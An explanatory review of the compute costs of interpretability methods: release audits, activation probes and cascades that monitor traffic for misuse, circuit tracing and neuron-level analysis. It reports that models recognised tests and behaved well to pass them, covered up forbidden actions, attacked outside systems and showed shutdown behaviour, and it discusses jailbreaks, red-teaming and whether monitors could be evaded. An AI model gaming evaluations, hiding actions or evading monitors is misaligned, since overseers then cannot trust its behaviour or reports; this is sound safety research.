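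This was a sensible way to answer the question, but when the method that needs less compute works, nobody learns what the other would have found. Researchers try compute-heavy methods mainly on problems where everything else has already failed, and any method is likely to do badly on those. Over many projects, researchers could come to think less of a method because they tested it on harder problems.

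The team makes an exception for tools that already exist. It says that circuit tracing should be a standard tool for researchers who have trained cross-layer transcoders available and can easily trace circuits with them. It also points out that simple techniques suit researchers outside the big companies, partly because these techniques "tend to need less compute".

### Anthropic's new priorities

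Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain fully how models work by splitting them into interpretable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) says that the team's priorities have "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team now puts more weight on work likely to help with safety within 18 months, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

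Lindsey writes that interpretability is "needed for present-day safety work." One reason is that reading what a model writes may be becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also mentions real incidents, including attacks on outside computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Explaining them often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

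These arguments are about need rather than saving compute, and if anything they make compute-heavy methods easier to justify. The investigation of Gemini's shutdown behaviour needed no white-box tools because the explanation was in the written reasoning. If models do more of their important reasoning silently, reading what they write, which takes no extra compute, will work less often, and companies may have to use the compute needed to examine activations.

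Both teams now judge interpretability largely by whether it helps with problems in current models, though their reasons partly differ. Google DeepMind stresses disappointing results, while Lindsey stresses that the safety problems have become immediate.

### White-box methods in release audits

The effects of this change are easiest to see in Anthropic's pre-release audits. Its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a misalignment rate of 0%, which was suspiciously low. Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Lindsey's team took the difference between Sonnet's activations on a prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested a real user, then subtracted this vector while the tests ran. The misalignment rate rose to about 8%.

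Computing the vector takes two runs of the model. SAEs did no better than the vector, although Google DeepMind's researchers say they would have expected SAEs to help with a concept this abstract. They also note that the vector might contain ideas related to misbehaviour and so cause the misalignment it seems to reveal. They doubt this happened, but an auditor would need to check.

The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used natural language autoencoders, which need far more compute. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Writing a 100-token explanation takes about 100 times as much compute as the original model used to process the token being explained, in addition to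 the compute for training both copies. Kantamneni, who had led the unfavourable study of SAE probes, was one of the lead authors, so his negative results had not put him off compute-intensive methods in general.

In the Opus audit, the descriptions showed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed such findings with other methods, which matters because the training does not force the descriptions to be true. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the describing model can invent the thoughts an auditor is looking for, and that nobody can trace a given statement back to the part of the activation that led to it.

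Anthropic has also developed a much lighter tool for reading activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the J-lens, which shows the concepts a model is ready to put into words at each point, and applied it to auditing. The J-lens averages derivatives over many token positions to get one linear map per layer (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). For activations of length d, each map has d² entries, whereas an SAE with a dictionary 64 times as wide as the activation has about 128d². Like SAEs, the J-lens needs no labels, so it is an alternative to them for suggesting what to look for.

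SAEs are still used in this work. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey's team investigates a strange behaviour by trying latents, probes, steering vectors and anything else that might help until it understands what is going on. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme were still developing a new kind of SAE in June 2026.

These examples come from one company, which chose what to publish. They show that the people who assess a model before release now receive white-box findings, but not how much those findings influence them. Anthropic released both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Google DeepMind's comparable work on Gemini 3 Pro relied on language models reading transcripts from its training, which requires no access to activations.

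### Cost, results, urgency or ease of measurement

Compute does not appear to be the main reason for the move away from SAEs, because researchers moved away even from SAEs they did not have to train. Kantamneni and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used such SAEs and still found simpler methods better. Audits also still use tools that need a lot of compute. Anthropic, for example, used two extra copies of a frontier model to audit Opus 4.6. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 three weeks after its post on pragmatism, though it must have done most of the work earlier.

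If poor results are driving the change, it should be more selective, with researchers dropping SAEs for tasks where they did badly and keeping them where they did well. This explanation fits the evidence best. Nanda's team stopped treating SAEs as a promising route to better probes but still recommends them for generating hypotheses. The explanation also implies that a clear win for SAEs on a practical task would revive interest, however much compute they need. Jørgensen and Hansen's result is too recent and too dependent on labels to test this well.

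Urgency helps explain why two laboratories changed direction within about a year of each other, but not so much which methods they would choose. A team in a hurry will pick whatever works soonest, whether that is a pair of large models or a vector computed from two prompts. It would probably also return to slower research if the pressure eased. Google DeepMind especially values work that produces results within two to five years because it takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI in that time.

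Ease of measurement is harder to rule out. Detection and steering are easy to score because the researcher knows the right answer in advance. The main strength of SAEs is finding concepts that nobody has thought of, and benchmarks are least likely to reward this because nobody can make a labelled test set for such concepts. If this has biased the field, methods for open-ended discovery should look better once someone finds a way to score it. There is some sign of this in a benchmark used by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which AI agents must work out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the compute-intensive text descriptions did better than agents without them.

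In an earlier benchmark of this type, researchers had to find a model's hidden goal and could search a dataset that included some of the documents used to instil it. Google DeepMind points out that some of the successful approaches amounted to sophisticated text search, which might fail on a real model with no such documents to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their agents could succeed without the training data, which partly answers this criticism.

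### Benefits that come later

Critics of the pragmatic approach think that practical tests are unfair to ambitious research because its benefits take longer to arrive. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post cited Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. A related complaint, from the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that working with a model's internals adds overhead, but reviewers compare the results with those of methods that have no such overhead. The work that survives this comparison may not be the work that produced the most understanding.

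Google DeepMind concedes that this might be true. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, and they think some of it should continue. But they expect such work to be over-represented, because many researchers enjoy it most. A 2025 survey of the field, Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, offers some support for this expectation. It lists 33 papers on reverse engineering and 11 on detecting lies and deception, although its editors admit that their categories are untidy.

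The time limit may be the strongest point in the critics' favour. Google DeepMind recommends exploring an idea for about two weeks and then looking for a task that confirms its value. In two weeks, the group with eight A100s could collect activations for hundreds of probes, but it could train SAEs for only about ten of the 80 layers in a 70-billion-parameter model. The same deadline therefore favours methods that need little compute, especially at universities. However, Google DeepMind says the limit should be longer where experiments take longer, and a group that downloads its SAEs can start testing them on the first day.

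People can also use the argument from future benefits to excuse any disappointing result, so it gives a funder no way to tell a slow success from a failure. Its supporters could make it more useful by naming an intermediate result and the date by which they expect it. One such prediction for SAEs was that readable latents would make classifiers more robust on unfamiliar data, but the experiments mostly contradicted it.

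## Probes that run on every query

A detector that reads all of a popular product's traffic can use more compute in a single day than it took to label its data and train it, so those one-time steps matter little. Whether a method fits the compute budget depends on how much compute it adds per token. Linear probes, which had already beaten SAEs on labelled tasks, add almost none.

### A trillion tokens a day

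Suppose a linear probe is applied to an activation of 8,192 numbers in a 70-billion-parameter model. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, which takes 2 × 8,192 = 16,384 FLOPs per token. The model has already computed the activation to answer the user, so the probe doesn't require running the model again. A separate classifier with 8 billion parameters has to process the same text from the beginning, at 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token.

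| What runs on every token | FLOPs per token | Share of the model's compute | A100-hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 100% | 390,000 |
| Classifier with 8 billion parameters | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 11% | 44,000 |
| Encoder of an SAE with 524,288 latents | 8.6 × 10⁹ | 6% | 24,000 |
| Linear probe on all 80 layers | 1.3 × 10⁶ | 0.001% | 3.6 |
| Linear probe on one layer | 1.6 × 10⁴ | 0.00001% | 0.05 |

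The classifier would keep about 1,850 GPUs busy around the clock, while the one-layer probe would need one GPU for three minutes a day. Training the SAE takes about 530 A100-hours by the earlier estimate, and running it on all traffic would use 45 times that much compute every day. If each latent has its own threshold, the company could compute only the few latents it wanted, but each would amount to a linear probe whose weights came from the SAE.

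### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's first system of this kind used separate language models, one to read users' prompts and another to read the answers, to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic reports that the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. But it added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a 0.38% increase in refusals on ordinary traffic.

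Later in 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to get the same protection from computations the model was already doing (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). They trained detectors on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. Their better probes outperformed a separate classifier with roughly 2% overhead but fell short of one with roughly 9%. Retraining a copy of the model's last layer worked about as well as a separate classifier with 25% overhead. The true overheads of the probes and the retrained layer depend on confidential details of the model, so the team used illustrative figures of 0.1% for a probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer.

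How a probe combines its scores for individual tokens mattered a lot. Suppose a 10,000-token prompt contains 20 consecutive dangerous tokens that each score 0.95, and the rest score 0.02. The average is 0.022, barely above that of a harmless prompt. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest classifier in the study. The team fixed this with a running average, in which each new value is half the current token's score and half the previous value. The prompt's score is the highest value the running average reaches, about 0.95 in this example.

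The next version, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, scores the answer as well, while the model is still writing it. This complicates training, because the label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to be suspicious of harmless openings. The team therefore averages the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens to get z_t, and weights each position's error by

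w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ)

where the sum runs over all positions s and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Positions that already look harmful get most of the weight. In a harmless exchange, the same rule heavily penalises a single confident false alarm, which is useful because one alarm is enough to block the rest of the answer.

### Cascades

A cascade runs an inexpensive detector on everything and passes only some cases to a more expensive one. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a fraction f of exchanges goes on to the second, the average cost is

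c₁ + f · c₂

Anthropic first built a cascade from two language models. The first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average was 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage accounted for more than three-quarters of that. Replacing the first stage with a probe brings c₁ to almost zero, and the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to 0.055, an eightfold reduction that matches the team's reported figure. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, with the 8-billion-parameter classifier as the second stage, the overhead would fall from 11% to about 0.6%.

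In the final system, a linear probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The two make fairly different mistakes, so the combination does better than either alone. Anthropic estimates that the total overhead would be roughly 1% if the system were applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic.

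| System | Compute, relative to separate classifiers | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 28% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

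The probe-based system in the last row looks like an improvement in everything except refusals. It would refuse about 500 of every million queries, compared with 360 for the cascade of language models. This fits the team's finding that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did.

The evidence for greater security is weaker than the table suggests, because the lowest vulnerability rate comes from one discovery in about 198,000 attempts. At the separate classifiers' rate, that many attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. However, testers spent more than 1,700 hours looking for weaknesses in the system, and none found a method that worked on all eight target questions. These results seem enough to conclude that the large saving did not make the system much easier to break, but not that it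 improved security.

### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind used probes for a similar reason. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out that using a comparably capable language model to monitor every conversation could double the cost of serving the original model. They built probes to recognise prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, which is difficult because defenders ask very similar questions.

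Their chosen probe passes each token's activation through a small neural network. It then computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table compares it with a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a monitor.

| Error | Averaging linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
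| False alarms, ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11% | 7% | 14% |
| Misses, short attacks | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Misses, attacks spread over several turns | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Misses, attacks inside very long prompts | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Misses, attacks disguised by another model | 48% | 42% | 21% |

The very long prompts had a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly harmless code, so averaging scores across a prompt hid almost every attack. Taking the maximum score avoids this but risks false alarms, since a longer prompt gives harmless text more chances to score highly. One probe that used maxima caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The running average from Anthropic's earlier work missed 2% of the attacks in long prompts, but flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and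 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the chips' memory. That expense is small for a detector that will process all of a product's traffic, but it would have been a burden during research, when the team was comparing thousands of designs.

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade that uses the probe's classification when its score falls below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends only the cases in between to a language model. A cascade with Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and one that sent on 8% of prompts did better than either the probe or the language model alone. These comparisons have wide uncertainty. They also count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, so a company more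 worried about misses might rank the systems differently.

Google has since put probes based on this work into versions of Gemini that the public uses. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag possible misuse as Claude writes. By the criterion set out at the start, probes are standard practice in deployment at two of the largest developers, and both give cost as a main reason for using them.

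### From FLOPs to waiting time

A probe's FLOP count can understate how much it adds to the work of serving a model, because serving involves more than arithmetic. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured the difference at the AI company Reflection AI. Their probe has about 350,000 parameters and carries a small memory from token to token, so it takes roughly 700,000 FLOPs per token. The model it monitors, Beam, uses 23 billion parameters for each token, or 4.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs. By this count, the probe should add about 0.0015% to the model's compute.

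With 64 simultaneous users on four GPUs, the probe reduced the number of tokens the system produced by 4.8%, about 3,000 times the arithmetic estimate. The typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, partly because users receive each token only after its score has arrived. Giving the probe a fifth GPU cut the loss to 0.6%, but that means 25% more hardware just for the probe unless other work can share the GPU.

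Copying the activations out of the model seems to add very little overhead. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports no measurable delay when a 7-billion-parameter model handled one request at a time, and a 0.067% delay when it handled eight at once. Most of the overhead probably comes from scheduling and waiting, which better engineering could reduce. Even at 4.8%, the overhead is less than half the compute that the 8-billion-parameter classifier would add to the 70-billion-parameter model.

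### Where the savings cost reliability

A probe on Llama-3.3-70B is the clearest example of lost accuracy. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained the probe to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. It used about a millionth of the compute of the language-model monitors it was compared with. When the team allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%.

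Neither could be used alone on real traffic. If one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, a million conversations contain 1,000 high-stakes ones. The probe would catch 430 of them and raise 9,990 false alarms, so 96% of its alarms would be wrong. The probe is much more useful as the first stage of a cascade, because a false alarm there uses some compute but doesn't interrupt anyone. McKenzie and colleagues found that cascades often matched a language-model monitor while using a third to a half of the compute.

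A probe can find more harmful text than a prompted language model. Alfano and colleagues trained a probe on more than a million labelled passages. It found 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test conversations, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large general-purpose model prompted for the same task. The probe's specialised training may explain much of its advantage. The probe also raised false alarms in 18 of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, compared with one for Kimi K3, but it had to score every token, while Kimi K3 classified each session as a whole.

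A cascade also misses any attack that looks harmless to the first stage, because that attack never reaches the second. If each stage catches 95% of the attacks it examines, the cascade catches only about 90%. Attackers will look for whatever the probe misses, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that results on a fixed set of attacks may not hold up against people who target the probe. Their study did not test this, so the later 1,700 hours of attacks are more informative than the original accuracy figures.

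A more ordinary problem is that probes can fail on unfamiliar data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The probes could partly separate correct from incorrect long answers when the training and test data matched, but they mostly lost this ability when the training data came from a different kind of task. Probes trained on the new data worked well, so the information was still in the activations, but in a form the old probes could not use. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 examples from the setting where a probe would run were enough to improve it noticeably. A developer can collect such examples for ordinary traffic, but not for an attack that nobody has tried yet.

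The alarm threshold may also need resetting. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a threshold calibrated on only 100 harmless cases to keep false alarms below 10% produced a rate of 18.7% on test data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests remained about as accurate on later versions of the same model, which saves some retraining. But they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. McKenzie and colleagues saw a mild case of this when their probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so once they removed the word "emergency".

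Once the compute overhead is about 1%, false alarms may be a bigger problem than compute. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. After outside researchers found a way around them, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts routine coding more often. The company does not say whether these classifiers are probes, but some of the compute a probe saves could be used to run a stronger second stage that clears more of the harmless requests.

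More compute would not help with dangers that nobody trained a probe to detect. McKenzie and colleagues warn of blind spots wherever developers fail to anticipate a risk. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether their probe would work on a model trying to evade it.

A high probe score doesn't explain why a model behaved as it did, such as whether a model that wrote insecure code was confused or acting on a harmful goal. To find this out, Google DeepMind suggests a further layer, in which AI agents use interpretability tools to investigate the behaviour that monitors flag. Each investigation can use a lot of compute because investigations are rare. If the monitors flag one exchange in 2,000, and investigating it takes 100 times as much compute as the exchange itself, the investigations add 5% to the product's compute. Investigating every exchange would multiply the product's compute by about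 100.

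## Circuit tracing: an expensive replacement model and a return to neurons

In March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for following a model's computation from the prompt to the answer to find out why it behaved as it did. The method relies on a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which can have many times as many parameters as the model under study. In late 2026 several researchers argued that the model's own neurons, which need no extra training, are interpretable enough to use instead.

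### From a prompt to a graph

Feed-forward blocks are hard to trace because thousands of neurons contribute to each output, and most have no obvious meaning. Circuit tracing therefore starts by training a CLT to approximate these blocks. At each layer, the CLT takes the block's input and activates a few latents, each of which contributes to the predicted output of that block and all later ones. Replacing the real outputs with these predictions gives a "replacement model" in which latents take the place of neurons.

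The replacement model makes errors. When researchers study a particular prompt, they measure the CLT's error at every layer and token and add it back, so that the final output matches the original model's. They also freeze the attention patterns, which means that each token keeps drawing on earlier tokens exactly as it did for this prompt. One latent's direct effect on another is then linear, and the link from latent s to latent t has the strength

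a_s × w_st

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_st is how much t's input changes for each unit of s, not counting routes through other latents. One backward pass from t gives its links to all earlier latents.

The latents and links form an attribution graph. In Anthropic's best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph linked latents for Dallas to latents for Texas, and linked those to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas latents' activity with that of California latents, the model answered Sacramento.

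A full graph is too big to read, so an algorithm prunes it. If the Texas latents supply 60% of the input to the answer "Austin", and the Dallas latents supply 50% of the input to the Texas latents, then Dallas has an influence of 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% on the answer by this route. The algorithm adds up these products over all routes and discards whatever has little influence. The CLT's errors also have nodes, which mark the parts of the computation that the graph doesn't explain.

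Once the CLT exists, generating a graph takes little compute. For a model with 2 billion parameters and a 50-token prompt, 2,000 backward passes take about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, or four seconds on an A100. Reading the graph takes much longer. Anthropic's researchers said they needed a few hours to understand one, even for prompts of tens of words, and that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At three hours per graph, each satisfying explanation takes an average of 12 hours, and a hundred of them would take one person about seven months. The real figure may be lower, since some failures are probably obvious early.

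### Parameters grow with the square of the number of layers

A CLT is large because its latents write to so many layers. In a single-layer transcoder, each latent has two lists of numbers as long as an activation, one for reading and one for writing. A CLT latent also has one list for reading, but it has a separate list for every layer it writes to. In a model with L layers, that means L lists for a latent in the first layer and one for a latent in the last, or (L + 1)/2 on average. With the same number of latents per layer, the ratio is therefore

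CLT parameters / transcoder parameters = [1 + (L + 1)/2] / 2 = (L + 3)/4

This ratio is about 7 for a model with 26 layers and 16 for one with 62. A full set of single-layer transcoders already grows in proportion to L, so the CLT grows roughly with L².

The table applies this to the two models from the eight-GPU example. Dictionaries are again 64 times as wide as the activation and train on 1 billion tokens. The GPU-hours are for A100s and leave out the compute for running the model itself.

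| | 2 billion parameters, 26 layers | 70 billion parameters, 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in all single-layer transcoders | 18 billion | 690 billion |
| Parameters in the CLT | 130 billion | 14 trillion |
| Memory for training the CLT | 2 TB | 230 TB |
| GPU-hours for the transcoders | 290 | 11,000 |
| GPU-hours for the CLT | 2,100 | 240,000 |

The group with eight A100s could do the computation for the smaller CLT in about eleven days. But its GPUs have only 640 GB of memory, less than a third of what this CLT needs, so it would have to use a dictionary less than 20 times as wide as the activation. For the larger model, the CLT would take 1.4% of the compute used to train the model, which a big company could supply. It would also take almost 3,000 A100s just to hold this CLT in memory.

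These GPU-hours assume that the software multiplies every number in the decoder, the part of the CLT that writes. Most of that work is unnecessary, because nearly all latents are inactive on any given token. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind used sparse kernels, code that skips inactive latents, and found that compute then grew roughly in proportion to L instead of L². Sparse kernels don't reduce the number of parameters, though, so the team still had to split the decoder across many chips.

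Google also saved training time by starting each CLT from trained single-layer models. It set a high target for the number of active latents at first, then lowered it over 50,000 steps. In a related multi-layer dictionary built the same way, the latents' directions stayed fairly close to where they started, which suggests that the single-layer models had already learned much of what the dictionary needed.

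Even with these savings, Google released CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. The widest one for the 1-billion-parameter model has 512,000 latents. If that number covers all 26 layers, the CLT has about 8.8 billion parameters, almost nine times as many as the model. A CLT of the same relative width for the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 billion parameters and 62 layers, would have about a trillion parameters, roughly as many as Google reported for the whole collection. Google could probably have found enough chips to train one, but it would have had to decide that a single CLT justified that much compute.

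### Longer graphs from smaller dictionaries

Researchers can trace circuits in the larger Gemma 3 models with Google's single-layer transcoders, but the graphs will be longer than with a CLT. If a model carries a concept unchanged through ten layers, ten transcoders may each have a latent for it, and the graph will show a chain of ten nodes. A CLT can replace the chain with one latent that writes to all ten layers.

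Google's researchers compared the two on Gemma 3 1B and generally found, as Anthropic had, that CLT graphs were sparser. They needed fewer latents to account for a given share of the influence on the output, although the published curve covers only one prompt. Both kinds of transcoder improved when the team added a skip connection, a linear map from a block's input to its output. This leaves the latents to represent the nonlinear part of the computation.

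A compact graph can also be misleading. If a latent in layer 3 writes directly to layer 20, the graph may omit intermediate steps that the model performs.

A CLT thus mainly saves reading time, and whether that justifies the compute depends on how many graphs people will read. Suppose an A100-hour costs $2, a researcher's hour costs $100, and each CLT graph saves three hours of reading. For the smaller model in the table, the extra 1,800 GPU-hours cost about $3,700, which a team recovers after a dozen graphs. For the larger model, the extra compute costs about $450,000, which takes 1,500 graphs to recover. Sparse kernels would lower both costs. Few teams would read 1,500 graphs of one model before a newer one replaced it, but many teams sharing a CLT could together read that many.

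### Circuit tracing on a known circuit

The whole procedure takes little compute on a very small model. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained a CLT on GPT-2 Small with 49,152 latents in each of the 12 layers, using 100 million tokens. The CLT has about 3.4 billion parameters, 27 times as many as GPT-2 Small, but training it takes only about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or six A100-hours. Its token accuracy was 59%, presumably how often the full replacement model picks the same next token as GPT-2. Goodfire considers this consistent with Anthropic's results.

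Goodfire's researchers chose a year-completion task because much of its circuit was already known. In 2023 Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had found neurons in GPT-2 Small that make years later than the one in the prompt more probable and earlier years less probable. Goodfire's team built a graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and selected the latents with the strongest links to the ten most likely answers. They then ran about 100 prompts with different years to see how those latents behaved.

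The graph led from the "11" to the prediction, as it should. Several important latents were active before the larger numbers in a text, including dates, prices and percentages. But some promoted large numbers almost regardless of the year in the prompt, so they would favour 62 even after 1790. Another affected the answer only when the prompt's year was between 06 and 14. The neurons from 2023 had tracked the year in the prompt more clearly.

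The difference may arise because Goodfire selected latents with a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined many. A graph for 1711 seems to find the latents that matter near 1711, and a prompt about a war that began in 1760 might need another graph. If so, the hours of reading per graph understate the labour needed to explain a general ability. Goodfire also picked the clearest latents by hand, so its examples don't show how readable a typical one is.

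### Circuits made of neurons

A neuron, like a latent, reads from the residual stream and adds a multiple of a fixed vector back to it, so researchers could trace links between neurons without training anything. They had avoided this because they thought neurons had too many unrelated meanings and the circuits would be too big.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that, contrary to expectation, circuits made of neurons were as sparse as those made of SAE latents. The work, done with the research lab Transluce and first released in November 2025, used gradients to trace the circuits. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. On Anthropic's task about cities, states and capitals, small groups of neurons handled individual steps such as finding the state, and changing those neurons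 changed the answer.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had earlier studied neurons at OpenAI, made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that the field misread its main evidence for tangled neurons. Researchers usually explained that evidence by superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. If this were true, nobody could understand the network without first training something like an SAE to separate the concepts.

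Much of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, an old image-recognition model. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. After he retrained it on the same data and at the same size, but with newer architectural features, 99% to 100% of them were. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, whereas the superposition theory would predict more mixtures of unrelated concepts.

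For language models, Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. It counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but it used weaker tools on an older model.

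The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He counts this as one job that grew, but a stricter judge could count two. He also says the figure changes with how weak activations are treated, and advises readers to take it as a rough indication.

The technical evidence followed on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. If loss falls with training compute to the power of 0.05, as early scaling laws suggested, this is very roughly like losing 40% of the training compute. OpenAI's largest SAE damaged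 GPT-4 more than this when applied to a single layer.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

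The descriptions would work less well in practice than the 95% suggests. Suppose one passage in a hundred activates a neuron, and its description is right 95% of the time, both for passages that activate the neuron and for those that don't. Among 10,000 passages, the description would correctly pick out 95 and wrongly pick out 495. The repair test is more convincing because it measures whether the description captures what the model uses. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

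Separate work in Anthropic's fellowship programme helps explain why earlier studies were so pessimistic about neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented related concepts.

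Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to study "unlearning" methods, which developers use to remove dangerous knowledge from models. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide knowledge of cyberattacks without removing it. An auditor would want to know this before release, and Shone and Dunlap found it without using a trained dictionary.

### The replies to Goodfire

Three well-known researchers were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay hardly more than a hunch and thought it made the hard problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought it would give the public too optimistic a view of the field, because he estimates that people understand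 less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Neel Nanda called the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook for interpretability much.

All three responded before Goodfire published its technical paper, so Potts's complaint about a hunch is weaker now than it was in October. His other point still stands, because a list of what neurons do does not explain how they work together. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right for the same reason. Cammarata himself says the news is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

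Someone would have to combine many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families without mixture-of-experts layers, though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

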